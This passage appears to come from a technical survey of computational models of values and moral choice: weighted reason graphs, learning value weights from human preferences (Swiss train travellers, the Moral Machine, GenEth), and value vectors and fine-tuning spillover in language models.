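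Chang's *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* also denies that one option in these cases is really better and we just don't know which. Broome, unlike Chang, holds that "better than" is vague, so there is no definite answer to whether one option is better in such cases. The small-improvement argument alone does not decide between their views.

An obvious way to program parity is to give each option a range instead of a number, but a range loses information. A better data type is a set of reasonable weightings. Suppose accounting scores 8 for security and 2 for excitement, skydiving scores the reverse, and any weight for security from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable, with the rest going to excitement. Then the scores are:

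| Career | Security weighted 0.3 | Security weighted 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 3.80 | 6.20 |
| Accounting, slightly more secure (8.1) | 3.83 | 6.27 |
| Skydiving | 6.20 | 3.80 |

The more secure accounting job beats the original under every weighting, although their ranges overlap almost completely. Neither accounting job beats skydiving under every weighting, nor does skydiving beat either of them under every weighting. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

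A comparison function for such data needs to return "on a par" as a separate result. If it returned "equal", any small bonus would decide the choice, as it does with real ties. The machine also needs to remember its earlier choices. If it may swap freely between options that are on a par, it could exchange the secure accounting job for skydiving, then skydiving for the original, less secure accounting job, and end up with an option it ranks below the one it started with.

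### Weighing reasons in a graph

Weighted argumentation graphs still use numerical weights but allow considerations to affect one another. In one recent version, *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Lisi, 2025), arguments rest on explicit assumptions, and an argument's weight determines the weight of its attacks on others. With weighted attacks, a set of accepted arguments can contain some conflicts.

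*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) stays closer to the philosophers' picture of weighing reasons. A defeated argument drops out of Bench-Capon's graphs, but here an outweighed reason still counts, so several weak reasons can together beat a strong one. Each reason is a node that has a default weight and counts for or against one option. Other nodes change the weights of reasons without being reasons themselves. An amplifier increases a weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter sets it to zero. This allows for some of Dancy's context-dependence while giving every reason a fixed default weight.

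In their example, you promised your mother that you would eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece is sitting next to you. She stole a toy earlier today and regrets it. Your mother sees the girl's face and releases you from the promise.

| Consideration | Role | Default weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | For eating it | 2 | 0 |
| You would enjoy it | For eating it | 2 | 2 |
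| Your niece is hungry | For giving it to her | 3 | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | For giving it to her | 2 | 2 |
| She stole a toy | Against giving it to her | 3 | 1 |
| Your mother releases you | Undercuts the promise | 3 | 3 |
| Your niece regrets the theft | Attenuates the theft | 2 | 2 |

The program starts with the considerations that nothing else affects and works towards the options. Then it calculates a total M for each option o:

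M(o) = final weights of reasons for o − final weights of reasons against o

An option is permissible if no other option has a higher total, and forbidden otherwise. If only one option is permissible, it is required. Eating the cake scores 2 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so you are required to give it to your niece. The release and the regret are not reasons for anything, but without them eating the cake would score 4 and giving it away 2, and you would be required to eat it.

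The rule forbids any option that falls short of the best, even by 0.1, so the model has no room for acts that are admirable but optional, such as giving away far more than anyone could ask. An undercutter with any positive final weight, however small, completely cancels a reason of any size.

Modifiers act more gradually. Alcaraz and colleagues compare four formulas for them, one additive, one multiplicative and two mixtures. The additive formula subtracts an attenuator's weight from the reason's weight, stopping at zero. The multiplicative formula divides the reason's weight by 1 plus the attenuator's weight. For the stolen toy, both give 1, since 3 − 2 and 3/(1 + 2) are equal. For a reason of weight 10, the same attenuator would leave 8 under the additive formula and about 3.3 under the multiplicative one.

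### Estimating the weights from cases

Alcaraz and colleagues assume that experts can draw the graph but may not know the weights. Their program estimates the weights from cases in which the permissible options are known. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. The program starts with ten candidate lists of weights. In each of 100 generations, it scores the lists by how many cases they get right, keeps the better ones, recombines parts of others, and changes one weight at random.

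The method was tested on artificial data. A computer generated a large random graph with hidden weights and drew 500 cases from it, each with five options. The program learned from 200 cases and predicted the verdicts in the other 300. It was right about 90% of the time with 50 considerations and more than 80% of the time with 100. The choice of formula mattered little. When the program used one formula to learn from cases generated by another, its accuracy was still between 92% and 96%.

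These figures show that the algorithm can recover weights when the verdicts come from a weighted graph the program already has, but not that human moral judgements come from such a graph. Alcaraz and colleagues say the framework is not ready for real applications.

They also replaced the verdicts in up to 40% of the training cases with random ones, and accuracy remained above 90%. But random errors push the weights in no particular direction, so this test doesn't show how the program handles systematic errors. If every expert undervalued autonomy, the errors would all push the weights the same way, and the program would learn the bias.

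In a further test of how much the graph contributes on its own, every consideration had the same weight of 2.5, and the program was still right in 62% to 73% of cases. Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that good weights account for only 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy, but that figure seems to measure the distance to a perfect score. The learned weights raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points. Either way, much of the program's accuracy comes from deciding what counts as a reason, and for what, before anyone estimates a weight.

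GenEth, an earlier system by Michael and Susan Anderson, also learns from judged cases, but it extracts a general principle in a logical language. People can read that principle, which is an advantage over a list of weights. But GenEth treats all ethically relevant features as the same type, and its users have to remove contradictory judgements before it can learn.

### Two rules for the care robot

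In the care robot's case, forcing the patient to take her pill scored +0.2, reminding her scored +0.1 and staying silent scored −0.1. The rule for permissible options therefore requires the robot to force her and forbids a reminder.

Changing the weights does not help. If health has weight h and autonomy has weight a, the totals are

- force: h − a
- remind: 0.5 × (h − a)
- stay silent: −0.5 × (h − a)

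If h is larger than a, force scores highest. If a is larger, silence does, and if they are equal, all three options tie. No pair of weights makes the reminder the single best option, although many people would choose it. A designer could keep the model additive and give force a far worse score for autonomy, such as −3. Alternatively, "she understands the risks and refuses" could undercut health in the graph as a reason for force but not for a reminder. Force then scores −0.6 and the reminder scores highest. The same graph can cover a patient too confused to refuse, because the undercutter would be absent.

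Now suppose the patient can safely take this pill a few hours late. This attenuates the health reason, which has a weight of 0.4 for reminding her and 0.4 against staying silent. The autonomy reason keeps its weight of 0.3. If the attenuator has a weight of 0.2, the two formulas disagree:

| Formula | Health reason after attenuation | Autonomy reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.3 | Stay silent |
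| Multiplicative | 0.4 / 1.2 ≈ 0.33 | 0.3 | Remind her |

Both formulas yield a reminder if the attenuator's weight is below 0.1 and silence if it is above about 0.33. Between those values, the verdict depends on the formula, even with the same graph and weights. Such disagreements had little effect on average accuracy in the experiments with random graphs, but this robot faces the same patient and pill every day, so the same disagreement would recur.

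The multiplicative formula's verdict also depends on the choice of units. If the designer multiplies every number by ten, the reasons become 4 and 3 and the attenuator becomes 2. The additive formula gives 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than 3, so it still favours silence. The multiplicative formula now gives 4/3 ≈ 1.3, also less than 3, so its verdict changes from a reminder to silence although nothing about the patient has changed. To avoid this, the designer must treat the attenuator's weight as a ratio with no units and leave it at 0.2 when rescaling the reasons.

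## Learning what values mean and how much they weigh

The designer of the care robot entered its scores and weights by hand. A program can instead try to learn both from people. It needs judgements about one value at a time to learn the scores, which make up the grounding, and a person's overall choices to learn the weights, which make up that person's value system.

Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues split the problem this way in a 2026 paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They take the list of values as given and assume that a community broadly agrees on what each value means, though not on how much it matters. Their running example is a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. The scores are negative because they represent time and fuel:

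| Route | Efficiency (weight 2) | Sustainability (weight 1) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although the city route is better on the value with the larger weight.

### One reward function per value

A drive consists of many steps, and a reward function scores each one. The program learns a separate reward function for each value. A route's sustainability score is the sum of the sustainability rewards along it.

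The program can't learn these functions well just by watching people who act on the value in question. If someone always picks option a over b and c, the choices contain no information about whether b is better than c. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use comparisons. For each value, an expert looks at two routes and gives a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better the first one fits that value, with 0.5 for a tie. They interpret y as

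y = exp(A₁) / (exp(A₁) + exp(A₂))

where A₁ and A₂ are the two routes' true scores. For efficiency, the city route is 0.3 ahead of the motorway, so y is about 0.57. For sustainability it is 0.8 behind, so y is about 0.31. A neural network proposes rewards, predicts y for each pair, and adjusts the rewards to bring its predictions closer to the expert's answers.

If the network fits the answers perfectly, and a chain of comparisons connects all the routes, its scores can differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't change the routes' ranking. This proof covers only the routes in the data. Scores for other routes can be worked out if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. With three features, four well-chosen routes could then be enough to do this.

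### Finding one person's weights

The program learns the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour:

1. Start with arbitrary weights and combine the rewards for the separate values into one reward for each step.
2. Work out how someone with those weights would act.
3. Compare how often that imaginary person takes each action in each situation with how often the real person does.
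4. Adjust the weights to shrink the difference, and repeat.

This works only if people choose by a weighted sum of their values and use other considerations only to break ties. If a driver took a slow road to pass a friend's house, the program would wrongly attribute the detour to efficiency, comfort or sustainability, because those are the only values it can use.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). In the other, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, guided by sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned from 10,000 comparisons per value for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers.

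With the learned scores, the program ranked random pairs of firefighting episodes correctly at least 98% of the time, whichever weights it applied, and it ranked every pair of routes correctly. It then recovered the firefighters' weights to within about 0.002.

These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, because the simulated people did choose by weighted sums. In step 3, the program also used the simulated people's exact decision rules, whereas in practice it would have only a limited sample of their behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared the results with the true scores and weights but not with those of another algorithm.

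### Different weights, same choices

For some of the drivers, the program found the wrong weights even though it reproduced their routes exactly. One simulated driver had these weights:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

In this network, roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants only speed and comfort behaves much like one who also cares about fuel. The learned weights misranked about 5% of random pairs of routes, and the driver's choices could not reveal these errors.

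The error would matter if the roads changed. Suppose a new road is as comfortable as the old one and scores 0.5 better on efficiency but 3 worse on sustainability. The driver gives sustainability no weight, so he or she takes the new road. Under the learned weights, the new road gains 0.447 × 0.5 ≈ 0.22 for efficiency and loses 0.148 × 3 ≈ 0.44 for sustainability, so the program wrongly predicts that the driver will avoid it.

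More data of the right kind, such as choices where speed and fuel come apart, would correct this mistake. No amount of choice data can correct a more basic ambiguity, which comes from the scales. If s is an option's score on some value, then

2 × s = 1 × 2s

A weight of 2 on the score s therefore predicts the same choices as a weight of 1 on a score twice as large. In the first example, doubling the sustainability scores to −4.0 and −2.4 and halving their weight to 0.5 leaves the totals at −5.6 and −5.4. The driver now seems to care four times as much about efficiency as about sustainability, instead of twice as much, but would still make the same choices. We can't interpret a weight of 2 on efficiency until we know what counts as one unit of efficiency and one unit of sustainability.

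The experts have to say how *much* better one route is because, if they said only which route was better, the network could rescale the scores for one value without rescaling the others. The proof that learned scores are good enough for every set of weights allows rescaling only if the scores for all values are multiplied by the same factor.

Real experts may not be able to give such precise numbers, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking for ratings and calculating y from those. The rating scale then sets the units. If experts rated sustainability from 1 to 10 and efficiency from 1 to 5, the gaps in sustainability would be roughly twice as large as if both were rated from 1 to 5, and its learned weight would be about half as large. In the Shanghai simulation, the researchers put the features on similar scales by dividing each one by its total on the most costly path. But adding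 one wasteful path to the map could then change the units for fuel, which would change a driver's learned weight for fuel even if the driver cared about it as much as before.

A designer can choose any sensible convention, such as setting the worst realistic outcome at 0 and the best at 1 for every value. Weights can be compared between people or studies only if they all use the same convention.

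### Three groups of Swiss train travellers

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from individuals to a society, using real people's choices. The data came from an earlier transport study in which 388 travellers in Switzerland each made nine choices between two train routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that everyone understood the values in the same way, but allowed groups of travellers to weigh them differently. Their program assigned each traveller to the group whose weights best matched their choices, refitted each group's weights, and repeated both steps, with occasional random changes to avoid settling on a poor solution.

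With three groups, the average results over ten runs were:

| Travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

Business trips made up 23% of the group that put time first, compared with 9% of the whole sample. Shopping trips made up 16% of the group that put cost first, compared with 8% overall. The program had no access to the purpose of anyone's trip, so this is good evidence that the groups reflect real differences. The number of groups is less informative, because the program always used as many as the researchers allowed.

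The large weights on comfort are harder to interpret. The researchers labelled a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains, without asking the travellers what they found comfortable. In 28% of the choices, neither route was better on both measures, so the program could give them any comfort scores. With one set of weights for all travellers, it put 0.99 on comfort and matched 80.7% of choices. The researchers suspect that it did this by setting the unconstrained comfort scores to fit the choices. If so, the weight on comfort partly reflects other reasons people had for choosing a route.

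The program had this opportunity because it learned the scores and the weights together. A small example from the paper's supplement shows why the researchers wanted it to. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, and two groundings agree on how the options rank on each value:

| Option | First value | Second value, grounding 1 | Second value, grounding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
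| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Under grounding 1, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give A, B and C totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which fits the person's ranking. Under grounding 2, no weights produce that ranking. To put A above B, the first value needs the larger weight, but that puts C above B. A program that fixed grounding 2 first would wrongly infer that this person does not choose by a weighted sum.

The same thing happened with the train data. With one group, learning the scores first and the weights afterwards matched 75.0% of choices, compared with 80.7% for learning them together. But learning them together makes the score for a value depend partly on what people chose, so the two tasks are no longer fully separate.

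Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also trained a model that ignored values. It matched 96.4% of choices, against 84.5% for the value-based model with three groups. Much of what moved these travellers therefore did not fit a weighted sum of three named values. However, the paper does not report setting any choices aside for testing, so some of the gap may come from the model without values memorising its data.

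### Simulated societies

A second extension returns to decisions with many steps. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), the program starts from a fixed set of comparisons, then acts in the simulated world and asks people to compare the resulting episodes. For each pair of episodes, a person says which better fits each value and which they prefer overall. The program learns a set of weights for each group and a way of acting on them.

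The researchers tried this on 15 simulated firefighters with five value systems, and on 28 simulated passengers of a self-driving car with 14. The car's values were achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort. The table gives the share of overall preferences that each method matched on test data:

| Method | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Existing algorithm for several goals | 92.2% | 89.0% |
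| Method from the train study | 91.5% | 77.1% |

The new method also agreed better with people's judgements about what each value meant. In the car simulation, it matched 88% of their judgements about safety, while the existing algorithm matched 75%. The new method was less reliable at turning weights into the best behaviour. Only 47% of the firefighter groups it found had a way of acting that was exactly Pareto-optimal, though most of the others came close. The people were simulated, so answering questions took them no time or effort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would have to ask fewer questions.

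### Principles learned from ethicists

Earlier systems avoided the grounding problem by starting from features that people had already identified. In *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), ethicists used small whole numbers to rate how far each action satisfied or violated each duty on a list. The ethicists also judged which of two actions was better, and the program subtracted the worse action's numbers from the better one's.

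In one example, a car can take control from a driver who is drifting in and out of the lane. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores the reverse. The ethicist prefers taking control, so the case is represented by the scores for taking control minus the scores for leaving the driver alone, which gives +2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy.

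GenEth searches for a principle made up of alternative clauses that each set minimum values for some of these differences. It starts with a principle under which any action counts as preferable to any other. It then raises the minimums until the principle no longer approves the wrong action in any case, adding a clause whenever raising them would lose a correct judgement. A user can trace each clause back to the cases that led to it.

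Anderson and Anderson chose this method because they had proved in earlier work that fixed weights on duties cannot capture how duties interact. But their six driving cases do not require it, because fixed weights reproduce all six judgements: 1 for preventing collisions, 2 for staying in lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for the speed limit and 2 for preventing imminent harm.

The principle and the weights can give different answers in new cases. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian. One clause of the learned principle makes taking control preferable because the car would stay in its lane, but another makes leaving the driver alone preferable because it prevents harm, so the principle treats the two as equally good. With a difference of 4 on harm and 2 each on autonomy and lane, the weights favour the swerve by 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 6. Anderson and Anderson expected further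 cases to refine the principle, and this one would be a good candidate.

In a test of GenEth's principles, five ethicists each answered 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and refused treatment. They agreed with the program on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%, and on every question most of them agreed with it. But 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that ethicist, agreement was 85%. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that GenEth learns one set of preferences for everyone.

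### Weights from the Moral Machine

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) allowed weights to differ between people. Its data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. By October 2017 it had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people.

The model first translates the people and animals in a scenario into 18 abstract features, such as "old", "female" or "doctor". An elderly man and an elderly woman share the feature "old", so an answer about one is evidence about the other. The value of saving a group is the weighted sum of its features, and the probability that a respondent chooses to swerve is

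P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U₁ − U₀)))

where U₁ and U₀ are the values of swerving and staying on course.

A session has only 13 scenarios, too few to determine 18 weights, so the model is hierarchical. It treats each person's weights as a variation on a group norm and learns both at once. It also learns which weights are correlated. If people who value saving infants usually also value saving pregnant women, an answer about one shifts the estimate for the other.

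Kim and colleagues tested the model on samples of 4 to 128 respondents drawn from a pool of 10,000. The model learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Its accuracy improved as the sample grew, and it improved on simpler models that ignored abstract features, individual differences or the group. People also took longer over scenarios where the model predicted near-even odds, which suggests it had captured something about how hard the choices were.

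The identification problem also affects the overall size of a person's weights. Doubling them all makes the predicted answers more consistent without changing which answer is more likely, so small weights could mean that the person cares little about these features or clicked carelessly. After eight answers, a person's estimated weights also depend heavily on the rest of the group.

Later work on the same data questioned the list of features. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, trained a neural network and looked for dilemmas where it predicted better than a simple choice model. They then added six features for the type of dilemma, such as old against young or humans against animals. This raised the simple model's accuracy to 77.1%, almost level with the network. A weight for "old" was not enough, in other words, because it also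 mattered whether age was what the dilemma was about. (*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) also models moral decisions with this dataset.)

### Why Miriam wants a flu vaccine

All of these methods need examples that involve the value in question, but people care about many things they have never had to choose between. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He can infer this because a scorpion threatens health, which nearly everyone values.

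He proposes that machines infer values from other values in the same way. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, a program can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and from there it can infer that she will value other things she believes prevent it. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)]

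The probabilities are Miriam's own beliefs. If avoiding flu is worth 10 to her and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 10%, being vaccinated is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1. If she learns she is already immune, being vaccinated is worth nothing.

A flat utility function that stores 1 for "vaccinated" and 10 for "no flu" predicts that a person will get the vaccine, but not that she will lose interest in it once she is immune or that she will avoid a coughing colleague. A defender of utility functions could fairly reply that these predictions follow if the function covers only final outcomes and a separate model supplies her beliefs. The program would then have to represent how outcomes are linked, which is de Font-Reaulx's main point.

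The published formula needs a correction for longer chains. Suppose avoiding flu matters to Miriam only because it lets her attend a wedding, which is worth 1, and all the links are certain. The formula gives avoiding flu a value of +1 and having flu a value of −1. The difference is 2, so the vaccine is worth 2, and booking the appointment is worth 4. The value doubles at each step, although only one wedding is at stake. A designer can avoid this by defining V as the difference in value between having an outcome and not having it, and multiplying V by the change in probability. Every step in the chain is then worth 1.

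De Font-Reaulx reports no experiments. Inferring motives from actions also remains uncertain, since Miriam might get the vaccine to protect her grandmother or because her employer requires it. He suggests narrowing down the explanations using what is already known about the person. For example, if someone who hates anchovies buys a tin of them, he is more likely to have mistaken it for tuna than to have changed his tastes.

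### What people choose and what they endorse

Links between values help separate a person's values from mistaken beliefs. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who smokes only because he wrongly thinks it has a negligible effect on his health. If, for illustration, the pleasure of smoking is worth 3 units to him, a serious illness is worth −100, and he believes smoking raises his risk of that illness by one percentage point, then smoking is worth 3 − 1 = +2 to him. If the true increase is 20 points, it is worth 3 − 20 = −17. The first number predicts what he will buy, and the second is a better guide to what he would want if he knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which number an AI should act on.

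Correcting beliefs is not always enough. The dilemma types that improved predictions for the Moral Machine include those that set fit people against fat people and people of high social status against people of low status. A model may need a weight on status to predict people's answers, but someone who sees that weight in their own results might be ashamed of it. Kim and colleagues recognise that people act on socially inappropriate values and make mistakes, and suggest using response times to help identify the mistakes. But a quick and confident answer can express a prejudice that the person would reject on reflection.

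A weight may not reflect a value. The Swiss travellers who put time first gave cost a weight of only 0.04, and many of them were on business. They may care little about money, or their employers may have paid for the tickets. Asking travellers whether they accept their weights would help to tell these explanations apart, but the Swiss data contain only choices and basic facts about the travellers and their trips.

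## How language models arrange values internally

The programs in the previous section needed a researcher to supply the list of values, but a language model learns a great deal about values by learning to predict human text. It processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another. If the activations change in a consistent way whenever an answer appeals to tradition, researchers can treat that change as the model's representation of tradition and compare it with the changes for conformity or pleasure. They can use these comparisons to map a network of values that no one designed by hand.

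### From contrasting answers to a value vector

A value vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a value. To find one, researchers usually collect pairs of answers to the same question. If the question is whether a town should keep its old market, one answer might appeal to tradition while the other discusses only the cost. The researchers run both answers through the model, record the activations a at one layer, and average the differences over n questions:

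v = (1/n) Σ [a(question, answer with the value) − a(question, answer without it)]

Researchers can then steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it answers new questions. If v represents tradition, the model should choose traditional answers more often.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), the dot product is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 and each vector has length √10, so the cosine is 6 / (√10 × √10) = 0.6. Value vectors in real models have thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

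Rank correlation measures whether a theory and a model put pairs of values in the same order, from most to least similar. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an example with four pairs of values on a circle of 20 (the measurements are illustrative):

| Steps apart on the circle | Similarity in theory | Rank | Similarity in the model | Rank |
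|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 2 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 6 | −0.31 | 3 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 10 | −1 | 4 | −0.20 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0. The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, where d is the difference in each pair of ranks and n is the number of pairs.

### Looking for the Schwartz circle

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether value vectors follow the Schwartz circle, which places compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite each other. It uses a version with 20 values spaced 18° apart, so the theoretical similarity of two values k steps apart is cos(18° × k). The dataset has 26,428 samples, each with a question, a value, an answer that expresses the value and a neutral answer.

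People wrote most of the arguments used as answers expressing a value, while a language model wrote most of the neutral answers. Every value vector could therefore contain some of the difference between human and machine writing. The researchers subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one to remove what the vectors had in common. As with the adjusted questionnaire answers of Rudnev and colleagues, this lowers the similarities. For 20 vectors of similar length, the average cosine becomes about −0.05, so a slightly negative cosine is not a sign that two values conflict.

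The researchers compared the order of all 190 pairs with the theory. For the language model Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlations were:

| How the researchers obtained the vectors | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting answers, after splitting activations into simpler features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Contrasting answers, simple average | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Raw activations, without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
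| Vectors trained to change the model's answers (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

Instruction tuning is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The vectors in the last row come from a search for any direction that makes the model pick the answer expressing the value. They raised the share of such answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 and 11.7 for the two methods based on contrasting answers. So a vector can change behaviour almost as well without lying at the value's position on the circle. The gap was wider on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, where these vectors raised the share by 6 to 7.5 points and the other two methods by 17.6 and 19.9.

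A correlation of 0.51 means the circle accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in similarity. Abootorabi and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻¹³ of getting a correlation at least this strong if the vectors had no relation to the circle. But their test treats the 190 pairs as independent, although they all come from the same 20 vectors. A fairer test would be to shuffle the values around the circle many times and check how often a random order fits as well. The best result would probably pass, but some of the weaker ones might not.

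### A structure of values or of human text

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may learn how people connect values. If they do, their vectors should roughly follow the Schwartz circle, which came from people's answers to questionnaires. The differences between models fit this explanation. The match is closest before instruction tuning, and it improves with size within a model family. With the simple average, it rises from 0.25 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 for the 9B model.

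Some of the match may come from the dataset. Its 25,517 samples from human arguments cover only 9,324 arguments, so the average argument served as an example of almost three values. If the same arguments often illustrate both tradition and conformity, the two vectors will be similar even if the model does not connect these values. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a dataset in which about half the examples had a single value. The correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for the best method and from 0.22 to 0.12 for raw activations. They attribute part of the drop to the different mix of examples. Rewording every question and answer lowered the best method's correlation only to 0.44, so the result does not depend on particular phrases.

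Values that people often discuss together because they conflict would make a useful test. Freedom and security appear in the same debates, so a model that had only learned which values share a text would place them close together, while Schwartz's theory places them far apart. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which deals with detecting values in text, provides three arrangements that researchers could compare with value vectors: the theoretical circle, a circle in random order, and distances based on how often two values label the same text.

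Some evidence suggests that the arrangement affects behaviour. Abootorabi and colleagues steered models towards each value and measured how this changed their choices on the other 19. Methods whose vectors fitted the circle better tended to produce larger gains on neighbouring values than on opposing ones, with a correlation of 0.84 across 14 combinations of method and model. But the size of a method's effect on the target value predicted this pattern nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.78. The researchers also subtracted averages from the changes, so a value counted as "suppressed" may have risen less than the others rather than fallen.

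*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also found a partial match. It compared vectors for values that models express unprompted with vectors for values they express on request. The parts the two sets shared roughly reproduced Schwartz's four larger groups.

The simplest explanation for these results is that models learn from people's writing how people relate values to one another. The structure can still be real, because what people write reflects what they want. However, finding the circle in a model does not independently confirm Schwartz's theory or show that the model holds these values. A historian who values neither honour nor revenge can still explain how the two were connected in a feuding society.

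### Predicting the side effects of training

Training a model on one value can change how it handles others. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) for helpfulness lowered a model's scores for compassion towards animals below those of the base model, while fine-tuning on coding had no significant effect. Someone drawing a graph of values would have little reason to put a negative edge between helpfulness and kindness to animals.

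Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied this spillover on a large scale. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. They trained separate copies of four base models, each copy on one of 49 values, and tested every copy on all 66. The tests used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is how well the model followed a value before training, from 0 to 1, and a′ is how well it did afterwards, the spillover is

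(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell

A change in a value is scored as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as +0.5 and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5. When the researchers trained Qwen-3-8B on preferences, the target value rose by 0.33 on average. The other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18, so the average side effect was more than half as large as the intended change.

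Some of this movement is unrelated to the value in question. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that training a similar model on data meant to teach nothing in particular shifted its traits about half as much as typical spillover did.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the spillover before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted it, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between value vectors predicted it much better, and the best methods based on activations reached 0.45. The researchers built these vectors by contrasting answers that follow a value with answers that violate it. When they gave examples of such answers to the program that had compared the descriptions, its predictions improved substantially but remained less accurate than those based on activations. Much of the advantage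 therefore came from using examples of behaviour instead of definitions, which is useful to designers who have no access to a model's activations.

### Why the ceiling is 0.89

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so honesty is as similar to tact as tact is to honesty, but spillover between values can differ by direction. For example, training on honesty might lower tact by 0.3, while training on tact raises honesty by 0.1. A symmetric measure gives the same prediction for both, such as their average, −0.1, which would be wrong in both directions.

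To find out how much this asymmetry matters, Liu and colleagues correlated each table of spillovers with a symmetric version of itself. The correlation was 0.89, roughly the highest any symmetric measure could reach. Asymmetry therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 0.45 and a perfect score, and most of the spillover remains unpredicted.

Different models arrange these values in similar ways. When the researchers compared the tables of vector similarities from their eight combinations of base model and training method, the average rank correlation was 0.84. For the spillover tables, the average was 0.76, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 between models trained by the same method but only 0.58 to 0.69 between models trained by different methods, even if they started from the same base model. One method used pairs of better and worse answers from existing datasets, and the other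 used synthetic examples of good answers. Spillover, such as the effect of honesty on tact, thus depends more on the training method than on the base model. Some of the agreement may come from shared data, since every model received the same examples for a given value and method.

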